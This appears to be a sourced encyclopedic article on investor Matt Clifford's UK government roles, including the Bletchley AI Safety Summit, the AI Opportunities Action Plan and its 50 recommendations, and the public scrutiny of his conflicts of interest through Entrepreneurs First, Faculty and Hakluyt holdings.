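# Matt Clifford and the UK AI Opportunities Action Plan: his appointments, 2024 to 2025, and what followed

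## Matt Clifford's work and government roles before July 2024

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who has advised successive UK governments, first Conservative and then Labour, on artificial intelligence. He wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan (the Action Plan) for the Labour government, which published the report and its 50 recommendations on growing and using AI on 13 January 2025. He had held public posts since 2020 while keeping his stake in Entrepreneurs First (EF), the investment firm he co-founded, and much of the later argument about him concerns that overlap.

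He studied history at Cambridge, took a master's in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then worked for the consultancy McKinsey. He left in 2011 to start EF with Alice Bentinck.

### Entrepreneurs First

EF (Entrepreneur First in older documents) starts with people who do not yet have a company, whereas most venture capital funds invest in existing companies. Clifford told his old college's magazine, Clare News, in *Investing in talent* that twice a year, in five cities, the firm recruited groups of 50 to 100 people, often straight out of university. It paid them for three months in return for the option to invest if they started a company. Applicants do not need an idea, according to Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups. Participants spend the three months looking for a co-founder and developing a proposal. EF then gives selected teams their first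 funding, takes them to San Francisco and introduces them to other investors.

EF pays participants first and earns a return later, if at all, from its stakes in their companies. A share in a company a few weeks old is cheap, and a few big successes can pay for many failures. EF's returns therefore depend on how a large number of very young technology companies do over a decade or so, and government policy on AI can affect many of them at once.

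EF had paired founders into nearly 500 teams by the time Sifted profiled it. Clifford says on his website that the companies built at EF are worth over $16 billion combined. EF owns only part of these companies. He also says there that EF's holding company raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 billion. EF's backers include Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. The investigative site Democracy for Sale later reported in *Revealed* that Clifford had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms.

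Clifford most likely stepped down as chief executive of EF in December 2023. Early that month, the technology news site UKTN's *Matt Clifford steps down as Entrepreneur First CEO to focus on AI* (2023) quoted his LinkedIn post and reported that he had just announced Bentinck as his successor. ITPro's 2025 profile, *Who is Matt Clifford?*, also says that he stepped down in 2023 and stayed on as chair. However, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT) *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* still listed him as "Co-founder and CEO" in February 2025 and did not mention the chair position. That entry is most likely out of date, though he may have kept the CEO title at the one legal entity that DSIT named.

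The error matters a little because a chief executive is normally directly involved in what a firm buys, and a non-executive chair usually is not. But Clifford remained involved in the business after giving up the job. The stated reason for the change was to let him work on AI full time within EF, and in 2024 he ran an EF programme for founders who wanted to make a future with powerful AI go well.

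### ARIA and the Frontier AI Taskforce

Clifford joined the board of Innovate UK, a government innovation funder, in 2020. His longest public post was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he took up in 2022 and has since left. ARIA is a public body that funds research with a high chance of failure but large benefits if it succeeds. It is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, but is much smaller. In *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee put DARPA's budget at $4 billion a year and ARIA's at £1 billion over five years.

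ARIA has unusual freedom. Under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), the agency, not ministers, decides which programmes to fund, and it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The chair leads the board, speaks for it to the Secretary of State, and appoints each chief executive after the first. The chair must also make sure ARIA has a robust policy on conflicts of interest.

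The job was advertised, and the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde took applications until 16 March 2022, according to its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) Chair*. Kwasi Kwarteng, Business Secretary in Boris Johnson's Conservative government, announced Clifford's appointment on 19 July in the UK government's *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. Clifford took up the post on 15 August, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

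Clifford began working directly on AI policy in 2023, under the Conservative Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. According to his website, he led the design work for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up to test the most advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, another investor, chaired it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT's list of Clifford's appointments begins in August 2023 and doesn't include the design work, so it is unclear when he did it or on what terms.

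### The Bletchley Park summit

In June 2023 Sunak pitched Britain as a leader in AI safety, and on 10 August the government named Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, to lead preparations for an international summit on the subject, as Reuters reported in *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). Clifford took a sabbatical from EF to serve as the Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit. DSIT dates his appointment from 1 August to 2 November 2023, the second and last day of the summit.

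Clifford gave the fullest account of his work in evidence to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Most of the work was diplomacy. His side was in touch with the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly and then daily, spent a lot of time with the European Commission, and talked to the Chinese government through the summer.

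China's attendance was awkward, so the organisers split the programme. On the first day, all 28 countries discussed the risks of AI together. On the second, ministers from all 28 met in one track, while Sunak chaired another, without China, in which a smaller group of friendly countries and nine AI companies dealt with safety testing. Clifford reasoned that Chinese and western AI companies served entirely separate markets, and that such testing needed governments with a history of security co-operation.

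Clifford claimed four results beyond getting AI safety onto the international agenda. The 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They also agreed to a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. The nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. South Korea and France would host further summits. Clifford was open that none of this was binding. The declaration created no formal obligations, and the companies could in theory walk away from the testing agreement the next day. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak could feel satisfied, but that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to leadership.

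In that session, Clifford said that heavy scrutiny should fall on the few companies building very powerful models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He praised the government's policy paper on AI for leaving smaller firms that build on those models largely alone. He rejected the charge of regulatory capture (an industry bending its regulator to its own ends), arguing that the large corporations were the ones that had to open their models to testing. That is a fair answer about the large developers, but it does not address the policy's light regulation of start-ups. Clifford had told the same MPs that his day job was helping entrepreneurs build technology companies, "primarily in AI". Plenty of people with no investments share his view, and nothing suggests that he held it for the money. But the policy was also good for his firm, and no MP asked him about that.

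Clifford and DSIT gave different end dates for this job. He told the committee on 8 November that his last day was that Friday, over a week after the end date in DSIT's list. DSIT also lists him as joining the AI Safety Institute's advisory board on 3 November, and elsewhere in the same document as the institute's vice-chair. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked him on 8 November why he was not going to work for the institute, he replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders" and would help in whatever way it asked. He did not mention the advisory seat, but his answer is consistent with holding it, since an advisory seat is not a job.

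### Direct appointments and the rules on interests

DSIT classes Clifford as a "ministerial direct appointee". Senior public posts are ordinarily filled by regulated appointment, which covers only bodies on an official list. Departments must follow a Governance Code, which generally means holding an open competition, and an independent Commissioner for Public Appointments checks that they do. According to the UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022), direct ministerial appointments are outside both the code and the commissioner's remit. The minister chooses the appointee and answers to Parliament for the choice. ARIA's chair falls between the two routes, because the post was advertised but ARIA does not appear in the UK government's *Bodies and Offices Regulated by the Commissioner for Public Appointments* (2026).

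Labour inherited the rules in *Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2024), an internal UK government note that the Cabinet Office issued a week before the July 2024 election. Under these rules, direct appointments suit short advisory jobs, such as leading a review or championing a subject, which usually last less than 18 months and are expected to be unpaid. Appointees may give advice but cannot take executive decisions. Before each appointment, a senior official (in high-profile cases the Permanent Secretary, the department's top civil servant) must be satisfied that there is no actual conflict of interest and that the department has dealt with any conflict that people might reasonably perceive. Departments should announce each appointment and its terms of reference, but publishing the appointee's declaration of interests is optional.

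Direct appointment can be justified when a government needs a particular expert for a few months, because a full competition could take up much of that time. But outsiders cannot see why the minister picked one person over another, and the Institute for Government noted that governments had drawn criticism for filling such roles without a clear or transparent process. In a partial concession, ministers published guidance on direct appointments for the first time on 30 October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2025). Under the current version, the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), departments should not use the route merely for speed or to avoid a more open process. The guidance also creates a higher-risk tier for roles in high-profile policy areas or unusually close to ministers' decisions. For these roles,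 a senior official must interview the candidate about conflicts before the appointment. Clifford's later roles would almost certainly have fallen into that tier, had it existed.

Direct appointees have to follow the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019*. Under the code, they should declare private interests that conflict, or might be seen to conflict, with their public duties, and keep the declaration accurate. They must be politically impartial in their public role and must not use official information for personal gain. They have to tell the department before taking another job while in office. The code's only provision on jobs after leaving office is that they follow the rules of the body they served.

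The declarations go into a register of interests, which lists the person's shareholdings, jobs and other ties. If one of those ties affects a particular decision, the person recuses themselves, taking no part in discussing or deciding it. Departments also set wider conditions, called mitigations, so that someone with a conflict can still hold the post. For example, DSIT later barred Clifford from making new AI investments while he advised the Prime Minister.

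Recusal works well for a contract or a grant, where it is obvious which meeting to leave. It is much less useful when an adviser writes policy for a whole industry and has invested across it, because nearly every item involves those investments. Managing the conflict then depends mostly on the mitigations and on publishing the register.

At the time of the summit, the public had little information about Clifford's outside interests or how any conflicts were managed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published his register of interests on 10 October 2024, eleven months after the summit ended, according to the landing page of *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). The mitigations in the 2025 version relate only to his later post as adviser. By contrast, the UK government's page for Hogarth records that he and the Permanent Secretary agreed measures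 to cover his time as taskforce chair. Clifford may have agreed something similar in private, but the only arrangement he has described is his sabbatical, which took him away from EF's daily work but did not change his shareholdings.

### The change of government

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and on 22 July Clifford began work on the Action Plan for Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State at DSIT. Any explanation of why Labour was happy to use someone who had worked for Sunak relies partly on inference.

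Clifford was only loosely aligned with Sunak. His ARIA post dated from Boris Johnson's government, and he had told Clare News that his role was to maintain political support for the agency "within and across parties". He had also served on ARIA's board with Patrick Vallance, the former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whom Labour made science minister in July 2024.

Labour had not opposed the summit either. PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* reported its complaint that the government had not told it enough about the plans. Labour mainly wanted AI to bring growth. Matt Rodda, then its spokesman on AI, told a party conference event in October 2023 that AI would help Labour reach its target of the highest sustained growth in the G7 and should be discussed in that context, according to an article republished by OpenUK (2023). Clifford was an easy fit for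 Labour because he was a start-up investor who already knew the officials at DSIT.

ITPro, drawing on a Financial Times report, adds a more personal reason: people who had dealt with Clifford found him "warm and personable" and good at working with politicians. The same report quoted a critic who found it "puzzling" that he could go from running a safety summit to more or less writing the government's AI strategy. His 2023 evidence to MPs makes the move less puzzling. He said people kept asking why he, an entrepreneur and investor, was stressing safety when he could be stressing innovation, and he answered that the public would only adopt AI that was safe.

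## The commission to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Peter Kyle announced the commission on 26 July 2024, four days after Clifford started work, in the DSIT press release *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*. Kyle gave Clifford until September to deliver recommendations and announced an AI Opportunities Unit inside DSIT to carry them out.

The same day, Kyle separated growth from regulation in a written statement to MPs, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024). Clifford would deal with the AI sector and the use of AI across the economy, while the department would handle a law on the most powerful models. The law would apply only to the few companies developing those models and would give the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. Kyle promised to consult on it "shortly".

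### The terms of reference

The terms, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), are about a page long. DSIT set Clifford four questions:

- How can Britain build an AI sector that competes globally?
- How can it adopt AI to raise growth and support the government's five "missions", its main policy goals?
- How can the state use AI to improve citizens' dealings with it, and encourage wider use?
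- How can Britain strengthen what adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulatory reform?

Clifford was to draw on research and on interviews with people from industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society. He reported to the Secretary of State. DSIT officials would help him prepare the plan and deal with any conflicts of interest, and DSIT committed to publishing it once it was finished.

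Neither safety nor copyright appears in the terms. Omitting safety makes sense, because Kyle was handling the regulation of powerful models separately, and his statement did ask for "responsible" adoption. Omitting copyright is more awkward. "Regulatory reforms" was broad enough to include it, and Clifford later made a recommendation about it, but a publisher or musician reading the terms in July 2024 would have had little reason to get in touch. The terms also do not specify who would approve the final text or include the word "independent".

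In September 2024, a member of the public asked DSIT how many conflicts of interest its officials had identified. In its freedom of information reply, *Response* (2024), the department said it held no total, but that the Permanent Secretary had agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations" in Clifford's terms of appointment. The request also led DSIT to publish his register of interests, five weeks after the role ended.

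### Six weeks of work and a four-month wait

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lists Clifford as "Lead Reviewer" from 22 July to 3 September 2024. In late August he was still expected to deliver in September, ahead of the government's autumn financial statement, according to Gulf Today's *UK reshapes AI strategy to cut costs* (2024). On 31 October Kyle said the plan was "landing in the coming weeks and months" (Hersey, *UK plan for AI regulatory reform may yet be months away*, 2024). Patrick Vallance, the science minister, promised it "soon" on 2 January 2025, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DSIT published the plan on 13 January.

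Clifford may well have met his deadline for giving Kyle his recommendations. Kyle's July statement set no date for publishing them. Alan Mak, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, told the Commons on publication day that the plan had been ready in September and due out in November. He accused Labour of timing the release to distract from the Chancellor's troubles. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th January 2025* (2025), Kyle addressed several of Mak's other points but not the delay.

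Administrative work probably explains most of the delay. The government published its formal response on the same day as the Action Plan, with a reply and a timetable for every recommendation, and several departments had to agree to it. Footnotes in the Action Plan show that someone was still consulting sources on 15 October and 3 December, and a footnote in the response carries the date 4 December. So ministers probably had a draft by early autumn and held it while officials revised the text and negotiated the reply. This inference doesn't rule out Mak's claim about the choice of day.

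### How independent the report was

DSIT labels the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) an "Independent report" on its publication page. Kyle relied on that label in the Commons when Mak mocked the text as "Labour gobbledegook", replying, "I did not author it".

On 4 February 2025, DSIT received two written parliamentary questions, one asking whether it had edited the plan before publication and the other whether it had requested changes. Parallel Parliament's entries for the questions show that Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave the same answer to both on 12 February. She called the plan an independent report and said that Clifford had consulted widely and "regularly updated ministers on progress before submitting the final plan". She did not answer either question directly. This is weak evidence of editing, because it would have been easy to say that the department had left the text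 alone, but ministers often give evasive answers to harmless questions.

There is better evidence that officials contributed to the content. The terms of reference provided for their help. Clark said in another answer on Parallel Parliament that the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that works to speed up regulation of new technology, had "contributed to the development" of the plan. The estimate of how many more AI professionals Britain needs comes from internal DSIT figures. But parts of the text are in the first person, and Clifford asked for several things that ministers then declined to promise. The Action Plan was most likely Clifford's own argument, prepared with a lot of official help and with ministers following its progress. That is fairly normal for a review of this kind, but calling it "independent" overstates how separate it was from government.

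### What Clifford argued

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) makes 50 recommendations in three sections. Thirty concern foundations such as computing, data, skills and regulation, 19 concern the use of AI in government and business, and one concerns British companies at the forefront of the technology. Clifford gave four guiding principles: be on the side of innovators, make government a better customer for AI, attract capital and talent, and build on existing British strengths.

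He called his central argument an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from using current systems and from better infrastructure. If progress continued, a country with no stake in the technology would leave decisions about its future to others. He concluded that underinvesting was the greater risk. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much the investment would cost, and Clifford gave no overall figure. Some of his evidence for the benefits was also weak. The claim that AI assistants free up to 20% of an employee's time rests on interviews with unnamed business leaders. The estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First.

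In recommendations 1 to 3, on computing capacity, Clifford asked for a long-term plan with a ten-year investment commitment. He also asked for the AI Research Resource, the public supercomputers that researchers use for AI, to expand at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times as much computing by then, so the expansion would require roughly two and a half times the hardware spending. He assumed that computing needs would grow fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years, so even the expanded resource would fall well behind the computing used for the largest commercial models. Clifford accepted that publicly controlled computing would be the smallest part of Britain's supply. He wanted programme directors to allocate it in large amounts to a few projects, on the model of DARPA or ARIA, the agency he chaired.

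In summer 2024, Labour dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second). Kyle told MPs that the Conservatives had never allocated the money. A DSIT spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the Action Plan would identify how to improve Britain's computing. Clifford excluded the exascale machine from his review but wrote that the case for one was already well established.

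Recommendation 4 was to create AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get faster planning approval and better access to power. Clifford suggested former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, which have spare energy capacity, and proposed a pilot at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

**Data (recommendations 7 to 13).** Clifford recommended that the government quickly identify at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI researchers and companies, and that it offer access to data together with computing time to attract start-ups. He also wanted the state to decide what new data to collect, instead of only releasing what it already had. Recommendation 13 was to create a copyright-cleared collection of British media that Britain could license abroad for training AI.

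Recommendations 23 to 30 covered regulation and copyright. Although safety was not in his terms, Clifford called for the AI Safety Institute to keep growing and for the government to say quickly how it would regulate the most powerful models. He was much more wary of other regulation. He suggested that if regulators did too little to promote innovation, ministers should consider a central body that could license trials of AI products and override individual sectors' rules.

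Recommendation 24, on text and data mining, caused the most controversy. Text and data mining means using computers to copy and analyse large amounts of material, including to train AI models. Clifford wanted British law on it to be "at least as competitive as the EU", where developers may generally mine published work unless the rights holder opts out. He argued that legal uncertainty was holding back both AI companies and the creative industries. Many in the creative industries thought existing law was clear enough and protected them. Some critics also linked the recommendation to his investments.

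Clifford doubted that the market alone would fund a British challenger to the leading AI companies. In recommendation 50, he proposed a government unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest in companies, create joint ventures and offer them computing, data and help with recruiting from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the technology was governed. His models were Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. The proposal was very interventionist for a venture investor, and it would put the state into much the same business as his own firm.

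### Did the government accept all 50?

Kyle told the Commons that the government was "accepting all 50 recommendations", but DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) marks only 47 as "Agree". It marks two as "Partially agree" and, for recommendation 24, records only that the government had launched a consultation. The law firm Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published* also counts 47 as agreed, while the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and Government Response published* counts 48.

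Even where the government answered "Agree", it often promised less than Clifford had asked for. The table lists the three exceptions and four of the clearest examples of this.

| No. | What Clifford asked for | Official reply | What ministers promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A computing plan with a ten-year investment commitment | Agree | A strategy and a ten-year "roadmap" |
| 13 | A copyright-cleared British media dataset | Partially agree | Talks about what role government might play |
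| 21 | New visa pathways for graduates of top AI universities | Partially agree | A statement in the Industrial Strategy; existing visa routes |
| 24 | Text and data mining rules as competitive as the EU's | None | A consultation |
| 28 | A requirement that all regulators report yearly on AI innovation | Agree | Requests to regulators with significant AI activity |
| 36 | Pay for government AI staff of at least 75% of private-sector rates | Agree | More work on hiring, with no pay commitment |
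| 50 | A unit able to invest directly in companies | Agree | A unit offering sites, data, recruitment and security contacts, with no mention of investment |

A government is entitled to scale down an adviser's proposals, and most of the 47 replies follow the recommendations fairly closely. But Kyle's claim caused a problem on copyright. The consultation was open until 25 February, and one of its options was to leave the law unchanged. The Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage asked whether the plan made "a nonsense of that consultation". Kyle replied that ministers were "open minded", which is hard to reconcile with having accepted recommendation 24 that day. The written response described the government's position more accurately.

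Funding was also uncertain. When asked in February 2025 for the budget of UK Sovereign AI, DSIT gave no figure, according to Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Mak*. DSIT described the whole plan as "fully funded" under the current spending review, but said departments were still working through the details.

### First responses

AI companies mostly liked the plan. techUK's *The UK's AI moment*, from the industry's trade body, called the approach ambitious, and ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* found that technology firms broadly welcomed it. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), thought the welcome unsurprising for a plan devoted to promoting AI.

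Civil society groups were more divided. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which campaigns for better use of data, had contributed during the summer. Its *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* welcomed much of the result but saw gaps in public involvement, data standards and funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, warned that there would be "no bigger roadblock" to AI's potential than a loss of public confidence. The Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins quoted that warning in the Commons and urged Kyle to reconsider an opt-out system for copyright. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party said artists faced having their work "ingested" without payment or permission.

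### Delivery since January 2025

Ministers gave the AI Opportunities Unit the job of tracking progress across government and reporting to the Technology Secretary. In the latest overall count, dated 29 January 2026, DSIT said in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Those commitments were DSIT's own, and several were weaker than Clifford's recommendations. In recommendation 18, for example, he had asked for a flagship scholarship for both undergraduates and master's students. The main new scholarship, the Spärck, is for master's students only, and a separate scheme covers undergraduates.

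The government made real progress on infrastructure. It had designated five AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire, though most of the data centres were still unbuilt. According to DSIT, public AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, with a target of 420 by 2030. However, the main new machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, was well under way before Clifford's report came out. The government also committed £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, having dropped the earlier one in 2024.

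UK Sovereign AI ended up closer to Clifford's design than to the government's cautious response. DSIT gave it a budget of up to £500 million and a remit to invest in British AI companies, and chose James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton as its chair.

Regulation moved more slowly. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) found that the government had met only half of the regulation recommendations, and graded the overall result "a solid C". DSIT reported £240 million for the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) but no law on powerful models, although Kyle had promised eighteen months earlier to consult on one shortly. Its progress report also listed no change to the rules on text and data mining, eleven months after the consultation on them had closed.

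Some work on the plan has continued since that count. Clifford's recommendation 48 called for "AI Sector Champions" to draw up adoption plans for major industries. The government had appointed eight by January 2026, and the Cabinet Office first published *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) in June and updated it on 16 November.

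## The post of Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser

On 13 January 2025, the day DSIT published the Action Plan, Prime Minister Keir Starmer appointed Clifford as an adviser to help carry it out. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) describes the post as unpaid and reporting to both Starmer and Kyle. His term was due to run until 12 January 2026. The post took one day a week, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

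The post was another direct ministerial appointment, as Feryal Clark confirmed on 21 January in reply to a written question. The questioner had also asked whether Clifford had declared any political activity, but Clark did not address that.

The government gave him four duties:

- advising on policies to grow the AI sector and spread the use of AI across the economy
- advising on how to attract talented people and leading entrepreneurs to Britain
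- acting as an ambassador on AI inside and outside government, including with the leading AI companies
- advising on how Britain could strengthen its "sovereign" AI, meaning the capability it controls itself

The second duty is close to EF's own business. Hersey (2025), in *Investor Clifford, Google DeepMind's Hassabis to advise UK on AI*, reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is one of EF's backers, was also advising the government.

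### What he did between January and July 2025

There is little public evidence of Clifford's work in the post. He attended meetings of the AI Energy Council, which DSIT and the energy department set up to work out how to power AI, according to the UK government's *AI Energy Council*. The UK government's *AI Energy Council minutes* (2025) list him among the officials at the first meeting, on 8 April, which executives from Google, Amazon and Microsoft also attended. He also attended the second meeting, in June, according to the UK government.

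Kyle's own meetings are better documented. DSIT's (2025) lists for January to March include four meetings with Anthropic, the American AI company that Clifford joined in 2026. At one of them, on 13 February, Kyle signed a partnership agreement with the company. Clifford may well have helped, since dealing with such companies was part of his job, but he does not appear in Kyle's entries.

Clifford's absence from a minister's published list of meetings is weak evidence that he stayed away. The April to June list from DSIT (2025) includes the Energy Council meeting of 8 April but leaves him out, although the minutes show that he attended. Ministers' lists mainly cover outside organisations, and DSIT apparently treated him as an insider. For special advisers, the political staff who work for ministers, DSIT publishes only gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures. Clifford was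 not a special adviser, and DSIT does not appear to have published a list of his meetings under any other heading.

On 5 June, in a House of Lords debate on DSIT's work, a minister said the government had made progress on the plan by opening applications for AI Growth Zones, holding the first Energy Council meeting and signing the Anthropic agreement. In the same exchange, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that ministers had promised details of DSIT's plans for UK Sovereign AI by spring and missed the date. Sovereign AI was one of Clifford's four areas, but as an adviser without executive powers, he could not have set the timetable.

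Clifford says that he served "in Number 10 until summer 2025". He left at the end of July, so at one day a week he would have worked about 28 days. DSIT nevertheless told Parliament in December 2025 that the appointment was still current, and ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed it in January.

### The conditions on his interests

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published 15 conditions that Clifford had accepted with the post. Some largely repeat the code of conduct for direct appointees, but another required him to get the Permanent Secretary's agreement before taking any other job during his term.

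The stricter conditions applied to companies with a significant part of their business in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, British digital skills, or computing and digital infrastructure. Clifford could not make new investments in these companies during his term, and he had to stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in them. He needed the Permanent Secretary's written agreement to change the size of a holding. If the Permanent Secretary let him sell, they could also decide whether he kept any gain above the holding's value on the day before his term began. He also had to stay out of all public-sector procurement decisions.

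Under a separate condition, Clifford could not take part in EF's investment decisions, give it investment advice, or advise the AI companies it had backed. The condition also barred EF from investing in any AI company that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The limits on Clifford lasted until 10 weeks after he left, which would have been about 9 October 2025. The Permanent Secretary could release him early after confirming that he had no commercially valuable inside knowledge of policy in the relevant part of the industry.

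These rules are fairly tough on using inside information to pick investments, but they do much less to limit the benefit an investor gets when government policy helps a whole industry. Clifford kept his stake in EF, and EF could go on backing AI start-ups without his involvement. If policy made British AI companies generally more valuable, he stood to gain, and the conditions would not have affected that gain unless he sold during his term. The obvious remedy was for him to sell his stake, but that was probably never realistic for an unpaid job of one day a week.

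Clifford also had to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest. DSIT presumably meant this rule to cover only matters affecting particular companies, since almost everything in his job affected AI investors.

### How the Faculty condition worked

Faculty Science, a London AI firm, was the only company whose shares DSIT required Clifford to sell, most likely because the firm had worked closely with the government. He agreed to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell them as soon as he could. If he had not sold them within six months, he and DSIT would decide what to do next.

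The condition also capped the price at the shares' value when he signed the agreement, so nothing he did as adviser could raise what he made from the sale. That value was normally taken from the company's latest valuation.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) recorded the sale on 24 February 2025, six weeks into his term. Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy all of Faculty in January 2026. The two firms did not disclose the terms, but BusinessCloud put the deal at more than $1 billion. Having sold, Clifford missed any rise in Faculty's value over that year, but how much he gave up is unclear because DSIT published neither the size of his holding nor the price he got.

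The condition worked, but it came late, and Clifford most likely still owned the shares while he was writing the Action Plan. A member of the public asked for his declarations and those of the investor Saul Klein because both men held Faculty shares and government posts. The request led DSIT to publish Clifford's register on 10 October 2024, after the review had ended. The people he consulted on the plan could not look up his shareholdings on a government website at the time.

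### The Hakluyt seat

In January 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the register omitted Clifford's role on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, which he had joined in June 2024, a month before he started on the plan. Hakluyt Capital is the investment arm of Hakluyt, a corporate advisory firm founded by former MI6 officers. Its fund had raised more than $50 million, according to Hakluyt, and had invested in several AI companies, including the health firm Viz.ai and the security firm Calypso AI.

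Clifford replied that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no board meetings, and that he had not advised on any AI company. DSIT at first said he had left. After the newsletter pointed out that he was still on Hakluyt Capital's website, the firm said he had stepped down that same week. DSIT also said he had declared all relevant outside interests to the department "in full", but did not explain why the seat was missing from the register.

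The headline is unfair to Clifford, because the omission was almost certainly DSIT's fault. Democracy for Sale itself understood that he had told DSIT about the seat. He had also declared it to ARIA, whose *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024), dated 8 July, listed it two weeks before he began the review. ARIA listed it again on 10 October, the day DSIT published a register without it, and still listed it on 15 January 2025.

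The more serious concern was Varun Chandra's connection to the fund. openDemocracy's late 2024 article *No 10 advisor involved in AI policy has financial interests in AI* mentioned Clifford's seat but was mainly about Chandra, who co-founded Hakluyt Capital and kept a stake in the fund after becoming Starmer's business adviser in July 2024. On 15 August 2024, he and Clifford co-chaired a Downing Street meeting with the heads of major AI companies, although Chandra had no public role in Clifford's review. A Downing Street source said that Chandra had declared all his interests. openDemocracy did not report that the fund's companies gained anything from the meeting.

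### Accurx and the 449 companies

Democracy for Sale's January article also covered Accurx, which sells messaging and appointment-booking software to the NHS and had earned at least £27 million from it in four years. Company filings showed that EF held about 12% of Accurx on behalf of Clifford and other investors. DSIT's register listed him as an unpaid director of Accurx but did not mention the stake, and his share of that 12% is not public.

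Clifford said he had never been involved in any health or NHS policy that touched on Accurx's work. That may well be true of health policy, but one of the Action Plan's aims was to make government a better customer for AI, and a firm that depends on NHS contracts has an interest in how the state buys software.

In January, DSIT would not publish EF's other investments, apparently because it considered them commercially sensitive. It then released them under freedom of information law, and Democracy for Sale published the list in March. EF held stakes in 449 technology companies, many of them in health and life sciences. Neither DSIT nor Clifford had responded to questions about the list when the article came out. The release makes the earlier refusal hard to defend, since the names were probably no more sensitive in January than in March.

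Clifford's interest in the 449 companies was indirect, because he owned part of EF, which owned part of each company. If he had a fifth of EF and EF had 5% of a start-up (both figures are invented), his indirect interest would be 1%. DSIT did publish a separate, much shorter list of his personal holdings. In February 2025 it contained 40 direct investments (including EF and the Faculty shares he had sold), four investments held through a partnership, and six funds. The list included Helsing, a German defence AI company, and the San Francisco Compute Company. The newsletter's headline figure of "almost 500" appears to add EF's holdings to his own.

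Any stake Clifford held in his own name gave him a direct financial interest in that company's success. His interest in any one of EF's companies was usually smaller, but the register did not show which companies EF had backed, so readers could not check whether a particular grant or contract involved one of them.

### Reactions to his role

The creative industries objected most strongly, because Clifford's copyright recommendation would make it easier for AI developers to train on published work. ITPro, citing the Guardian, reported that Beeban Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, said of his role that if "you only listen to those who stand to benefit from a policy", you will hear that it is a great idea. She also called the government's copyright consultation "fixed" in favour of AI firms.

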